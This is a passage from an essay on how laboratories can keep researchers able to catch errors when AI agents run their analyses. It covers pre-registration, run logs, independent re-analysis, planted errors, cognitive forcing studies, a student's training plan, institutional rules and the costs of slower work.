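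## Ways of working that keep researchers able to judge results

A laboratory that delegates analyses needs people who can catch wrong results and students who are learning to do so. The table lists practices that could help. No known trial has tested any of them on scientists who use an orchestrating system, so "tested" means that researchers ran an experiment with other people, tasks or software.

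| Practice | What it should prevent | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the plan before the agent sees the outcomes | Choosing the analysis with the best result | Common in clinical trials, proposed for agents |
| Record every run | Hiding the attempts that failed | Tested with an AI auditor |
| Re-analyse the results that carry the conclusion | Errors built into one method | Proposed as a routine |
| Plant errors | Overestimating how much reviewers notice | Tested as a measurement, proposed as a routine |
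| Match checking to the harm of a mistake | Hurried checks of everything | Proposed |
| Think or predict before seeing the answer | Accepting the answer unexamined | Tested, with mixed results |
| Do a method unaided before delegating it | Never learning the method | Proposed, with support from related experiments |
| Explain the agent's choices aloud | Mistaking a clear explanation for understanding | Proposed |
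| Work unaided from time to time | Losing a skill | Required in some other jobs, proposed for scientists |

### Checking the analysis

An agent can try many versions of an analysis before anyone registers a plan, so withholding the outcomes is safer. In the liver study, a colleague could shuffle the donors' ages before handing over the data. The researcher and the agent would use the shuffled data to choose the filters, clusters and statistical test, then save the script. The colleague would then restore the real ages, and the researcher and agent would run the script once.

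Shuffling the data also tests the method, as it did in the reanalysis of the Alzheimer's study. But six donors can be divided into two groups of three in only ten ways, so the true division would look the most extreme by chance one time in ten. That is too often for shuffling to establish a real difference at the usual 5 per cent level, though it can still expose a bad test.

Withholding outcomes takes some of a colleague's time and makes it harder to respond to surprises in the data. The researcher can still explore the data afterwards if the paper labels those results as exploratory. The method works less well on a well-known public dataset, because the language model may have learned the findings in training.

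A record of every run makes it harder to report only the best one. Luo and colleagues, whose AI auditor found far more faults when it had logs and code, recommend that journals and conferences require both for research that AI systems carry out autonomously. Their experiment shows that the record helps an auditor, but it doesn't show that requiring one would make scientists more careful. Products such as Claude Science already save much of this record, so most of the extra work is in reading it. Researchers could make this easier by stating in their papers how many versions of the analysis the agent ran and how many gave the same result. A difference that appears in 19 of 20 versions deserves more confidence than one that appears in only one.

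Google DeepMind suggests a "Human-AI Interaction Card", which is shorter than a full log and lists the prompts and outputs behind a paper's key insights. A reader could get through a card in minutes. But if the authors choose what goes on it, they could leave out the analyses they abandoned. Even a full log covers only one project, so it wouldn't include earlier attempts if a scientist started again in another.

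In an independent re-analysis, a second analyst works from the question and the raw data without seeing the first analyst's code. The aim is to find errors that an accurate log would record but not flag. Repeating every analysis would cancel much of the speedup, so it makes sense to repeat only those the conclusion depends on. Experts found that 79.4 per cent of Kosmos's statements were right. If a conclusion depends on five results, each with that chance of being right, and errors are independent, all five will be right 32 per cent of the time. If we assume that re-analysis catches and corrects 80 per cent of the errors, that rises to 81 per cent, though a second analyst who learned the same bad habits as the first would catch fewer. At two hours each, re-analysing the five results would take ten hours, compared with 200 for every claim in a 100-claim report.

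Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 physicians trained in using AI six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. Some physicians also saw a reminder of ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings from three language models of different families. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than those who saw only the recommendations (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial didn't test the reminder and the light separately, so their individual effects are unknown. A similar light next to an agent's statistical test might help a biologist decide what to check, but it could be green for a faulty test if all three models had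 learned the same mistake.

### Finding out what reviewers miss

A laboratory can measure how well its checks work by planting errors. A colleague changes a few analyses, for example by counting one donor twice, keeps a list of the changes, and sees which ones the reviewer reports. The colleague then has to remove every planted error before anyone uses the results.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment that shows why planting errors in AI output can be worthwhile. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was right, the least experienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly and the most experienced 82.3 per cent, so the groups looked almost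 equally good. When it was wrong, their scores fell to 19.8 and 45.5 per cent. The planted errors showed how much the less experienced radiologists depended on the suggestions, and that even the most experienced often followed bad ones.

Planted errors can also help estimate how many real ones remain. If reviewers catch 14 of 20 planted errors, their detection rate is about 70 per cent. If they also find seven real errors in the same analyses, there were probably about ten in total, so about three remain. With only 20 planted errors, the true detection rate could be from 48 to 85 per cent, so from one to eight real errors could remain. The estimate also assumes that real errors are as easy to find as planted ones. Reviewers who know about the exercise may look harder than usual, which would make the laboratory's normal checks seem better than they are.

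Once a laboratory knows roughly what a check catches, it can decide where to use it. Let p be the chance that an analysis contains a serious fault, d the share of such faults that the check catches, H the hours that an undetected fault would waste, and c the hours the check takes. The check saves time on average if

p × d × H > c.

With p = 0.05, d = 0.5 and c = 2, a check saves more time than it takes, on average, if H, the number of hours a fault would waste, is above 80. A rough plot for a group meeting falls below that threshold, while an analysis that will start a year of laboratory work is well above it. For a result that could affect patients, H would have to include much more than lost hours.

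A laboratory with 40 hours to check 200 analyses could spend two hours on each of the 20 that matter most, instead of 12 minutes on every analysis. It would have to mark the other 180 as unchecked, because a casual plot can become the main figure of a paper six months later. Matching checks to the harm an error could cause is only a proposal, though one experiment supports interrupting people selectively. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), people made better decisions when the software forced them to consider the AI's advice closely at moments of high trust. Showing a ten-second "AI is thinking" message at moments of low trust didn't help.

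### Interfaces that make people think first

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested whether software could stop people from accepting AI advice without thinking. They showed 199 online workers pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly three times out of four. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others used one of three "cognitive forcing" designs, in which they had to decide before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to ask for it.

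| Condition | Right ingredient, all meals | Right ingredient when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Suggestion with explanation | 56% | 8% |
| Cognitive forcing | 57% | 27% |

The forcing designs more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong, but people with no AI still did much better on those meals. Across all meals, the designs made no significant difference. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people using the forcing designs chose correctly about 67 per cent of the time, compared with about 72 per cent for people who saw the suggestion at once. So the designs seem to have led people to reject some correct suggestions as well as wrong ones. Participants also found the designs more complex, and people who enjoy hard thinking benefited more than those who don't.

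Later studies found that the effect depends on the task. The review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) lists forcing among the methods with positive effects, but another review, *Who Does What?*, cites work in which forcing made automation bias worse. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a study in which 373 people judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, and none of the three forcing designs reduced the influence of biased recommendations.

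In one medical trial, deciding before seeing an AI system's opinion did not improve doctors' final answers. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, randomly assigned 70 American doctors to see the AI's opinion either before or after assessing difficult cases themselves. The AI-first group scored 85 per cent, the other group 82 per cent, and doctors with only conventional resources 75 per cent. The difference between the two AI groups could be due to chance, but on the final diagnosis and next steps the AI-first group did significantly better, by 8.9 percentage points.

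These results are less discouraging for forcing than they look. The AI scored close to 90 per cent on its own, and the researchers had planted no errors in its advice, so there was little bad advice for forcing to protect doctors from. Doctors who decided first also pasted their answers into the system along with the case. The AI had instructions to analyse the case independently, but its answers seemed to drift towards theirs. A scientist who predicts a result should therefore write the prediction where the agent can't read it.

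*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the way scientists use orchestrating systems, because its 214 participants had to review an AI's plan. The plans were for writing tasks, such as summarising product reviews, and three of the five contained a planted fault, such as a missing step. Before giving feedback, one group answered questions about the plan's assumptions, another considered what would happen if an important step changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

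People who examined the assumptions accepted fewer faulty plans than those who considered changes, but not significantly fewer than those who did no exercise. Their feedback was the most accurate on average, but in an analysis that adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, their odds of accurate feedback were less than half those of people who did no exercise. The trial therefore gives no firm reason to prefer this exercise to none. In separate interviews with 12 people, such questions led some to read steps they had skipped.

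Making checking easier may help more. According to *AI Watchdog*, five studies with 731 people found that explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* found that partial explanations, which leave people to work out the rest, protected them from wrong suggestions less well than full ones. Participants looked for the shortest path through a network or corrected spelling and grammar, and full explanations are probably quick to check in both tasks. *AI Watchdog* also cites a study of data analysis in which people verified and steered the output better when the software divided the task into goals and assumptions they could edit. For the liver study, such an interface could show "independent unit: cell" as a setting that the researcher can change to "donor".

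### Practices that build skill

The trials of forcing measured people's decisions but not their learning. Writing down a prediction could still help a student learn, since people tend to remember more when they produce an answer before seeing it. In the liver study, the student might predict that with six donors the test will find fewer than 50 genes. If the agent returns 4,000, she has a reason to stop. Each prediction takes only a minute or two, but she has to compare it with the result and explain any difference.

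Predicting a result may protect beginners least. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) looked at 206 cases in which 27 people had given an answer that differed from the AI's. People with the lowest confidence in their own answer switched to the AI's 82 per cent of the time, while those with the highest confidence did so 36 per cent of the time. A student who doesn't know how many genes to expect will probably accept a result of 4,000.

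A researcher could gain confidence in judging an agent's results by doing the method herself before she delegates it. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, programmers learned less about a new library when they had AI. This indirectly supports learning by hand first, but the experiment didn't follow people who learned that way and then switched to an agent. Google DeepMind proposes structured periods of agent-free work in graduate training and points out that mathematics students still prove theorems unaided. Learning a method by hand means weeks of slower work, including some time spent on error messages that teach her nothing.

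Having students explain the agent's choices aloud is meant to expose the illusion of understanding that Messeri and Crockett describe. The supervisor picks a choice from the log and asks what else the agent could have done and how that would have changed the result. The student answers without using the agent. This takes each of them perhaps an hour a week, and it fails if the supervisor can't tell whether a fluent answer is a good one.

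Periodic work without AI is meant to maintain skills that researchers already have. Reactor operators and airline pilots must complete a minimum amount of practice, but nobody knows how often scientists would need to analyse data by hand to stay proficient. A laboratory could find out by giving its experienced members a few faulty analyses each year and having them practise more often if their detection rate falls.

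### A doctoral student's first year

Suppose a student joins the laboratory that studies liver immunity. She knows biology and basic statistics but has never analysed single-cell data, which she will depend on throughout her doctorate.

| Work | At the start | What would move it |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering cells, choosing the test, comparing groups of donors | By hand | She can find faults in other people's analyses without the agent: delegate under review |
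| Labelling cell types, selecting public data, trying other thresholds | Delegate under review | She can't explain the agent's choices: do one by hand |
| Converting files, submitting jobs, changing the look of a plot | Delegate freely | An error could change the result unnoticed: review it |

She does the comparison by hand on three datasets that need different decisions. This takes longer than using three similar ones, but she can't finish by repeating the same steps. One dataset has separate groups of children and adults. Another has samples from the same people before and after a treatment, so each person serves as their own comparison. In the third, all the children's samples come from one laboratory and all the adults' from another, and she should conclude that the data can't answer the question. She may ask the agent to explain a concept or an error message, since people who used AI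 that way in experiments tended to learn more than those who had it write the code.

Her supervisor tests whether she can start delegating the comparison by giving her ten sound and ten faulty analyses in random order. She passes if she classifies at least eight of each correctly and can explain the faults. Someone who guessed would classify at least eight of the faulty analyses correctly about 5 per cent of the time, and at least eight of each about 0.3 per cent of the time.

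After that, she delegates comparisons to the AI system but predicts each result, reads the code that defines the groups and the test, and explains one choice a week to her supervisor. She goes back to doing the work by hand if she misses a planted error of a kind she should know, or if the laboratory starts using a type of data she hasn't analysed before. A new version of the model or skill package is a reason for closer review, because its default settings may have changed. If one of her results becomes the main claim of a paper, someone else re-analyses it, however skilled she is.

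Even the tasks she delegates freely need a simple check. After a file conversion, she compares the number of donors and cells with the original. This takes a minute and would show if the agent had merged two children's data into one donor.

If each dataset takes two weeks, the three take six weeks. The weekly explanations add about 46 hours over the year, the test adds 20 hours, and two later analyses by hand add four days. The total is about eight and a half of her 46 working weeks, or 18 per cent. Nobody has tested this schedule, and other laboratories should divide the work differently. A student who wants to develop statistical methods would do more by hand, while one who will use single-cell data only once might do better to work with a statistician.

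### What institutions require and what they could pay for

Journals and funders already have rules on disclosure and responsibility. In May 2023, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors told journals to require authors to disclose their use of AI tools. It also ruled out chatbots as authors, as arXiv does. In June 2023, the US National Institutes of Health barred its peer reviewers from using generative AI to write their critiques. From September 25, 2025, it also stopped treating grant applications that AI had substantially developed as the applicants' original ideas. The European Commission's guidelines of March 2024 hold researchers responsible for what they produce with AI and recommend that research organisations provide training.

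Authors can often satisfy a disclosure rule by naming the tool, without saying that it chose the statistical test. Many may not disclose anything. Gross and colleagues found that signs of AI-written text were far more common than disclosures in the dissertations they examined.

Some publishers and funders are adding checks. *Charting a Course for AI in Science* (Aiken, Batalis and Tananbaum, Issues in Science and Technology, spring 2026) reports that AIP Publishing, the American Physical Society and IOP Publishing have piloted AI tools that check citations, metadata and compliance with ethics rules. These tools can find an invented reference, but none of these checks would catch a cell-by-cell test. Google DeepMind reports that the UK's Medical Research Council has reinstated interviews for shortlisted grant applicants. An interview lets a funder ask why the applicant chose a method, much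 as a supervisor would, but it costs more than reading a form and may favour experienced speakers.

Training lags behind the use of AI tools. Aiken and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which 58 per cent of researchers used AI tools in their work, up from 37 per cent in 2024, but only 27 per cent believed they had adequate training. At least 31 per cent of researchers, more than half of those using AI, were therefore doing so without training they considered adequate. These are researchers' own judgements, and someone who is unaware of the errors they have missed may feel well trained.

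It is also unclear what the training should contain. The Hastings Center's *AI Agents Are Transforming Science Research—but Raise Ethical Red Flags* summarises an essay that recommends teaching AI literacy and bias detection. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments in a medical context in which warnings reduced how much people absorbed an AI's biases. But Parasuraman and Manzey's earlier review found that training and instructions didn't prevent automation bias. A lecture on AI errors is easy to give and may help a little, but a course in which students look for faults in real analyses would also show whether they can find them.

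The essay also suggests that institutions create jobs for AI-validation specialists. A specialist who spent ten hours re-analysing the key results of each paper could cover about 160 papers in 1,600 hours. A university could test the idea by assigning a specialist to randomly chosen papers and counting the errors found. The essay adds that some decisions, such as awarding grants or approving publications, may need strict limits on automation.

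Google DeepMind wants governments to pay for more experiments. It proposes that public research bodies rent bench space and equipment time to scientists who need to test an AI's predictions, and that governments build automated laboratories for shared use. The US National Science Foundation has committed $100 million to a national network of such laboratories. Google DeepMind is also funding independent scientists to test hypotheses from its agents. The company would benefit from public money that makes its agents more useful, but the laboratories would also help scientists who don't use those agents. More bench space would do little for the liver study, which needs tissue from more children.

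### The cost of slower work

Aiken and colleagues call for "speed bumps" that give scientists time to question how they use AI. One objection is that slower work also delays useful findings, which harms patients waiting for new drugs.

Checking results before following them up can save time overall. Suppose a laboratory follows up each promising result with a 26-week experiment, and one result in five is wrong. Ten results then take 260 weeks and yield eight real findings, or 32.5 weeks per finding. If a two-week re-analysis of each result catches 80 per cent of the wrong ones and rejects no right ones, the total falls to about 238 weeks, or 29.8 per finding. But if only one result in 20 is wrong, the same check raises the time per finding from 27.4 to 28.4 weeks. In this example, re-analysing every result saves time only if more than about one in ten is wrong.

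People may also slow work down by overruling a system that is right. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, clinicians included the correct diagnosis among their top three in 37.2 per cent of cases on their own and 57.5 per cent with AI suggestions, but the model alone achieved 77.1 per cent. If agents also become better than scientists at choosing statistical tests, routine human review could make some analyses worse. Researchers could measure the gap between the clinicians and the model only because each case had a known answer. A laboratory would need a similar set of analyses with known faults before it could safely stop reviewing.

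Some checks could also help laboratories adopt AI faster. Anthropic's *The Claude Science product guide* (2026) describes interviews in which 79 per cent of scientists named trust and reliability as the biggest barrier to adopting AI. A laboratory that knows how often the AI makes errors can delegate more of the work where errors are rare.

The objection is stronger against the student's eight and a half weeks of practice, because the benefit comes years later and may go to another laboratory. But an urgent project doesn't have to wait for her, because an experienced colleague can run that analysis with the agent while she practises on data from a finished study. Her practice then mainly delays her own first paper, and a department that counts only papers would penalise her for that.
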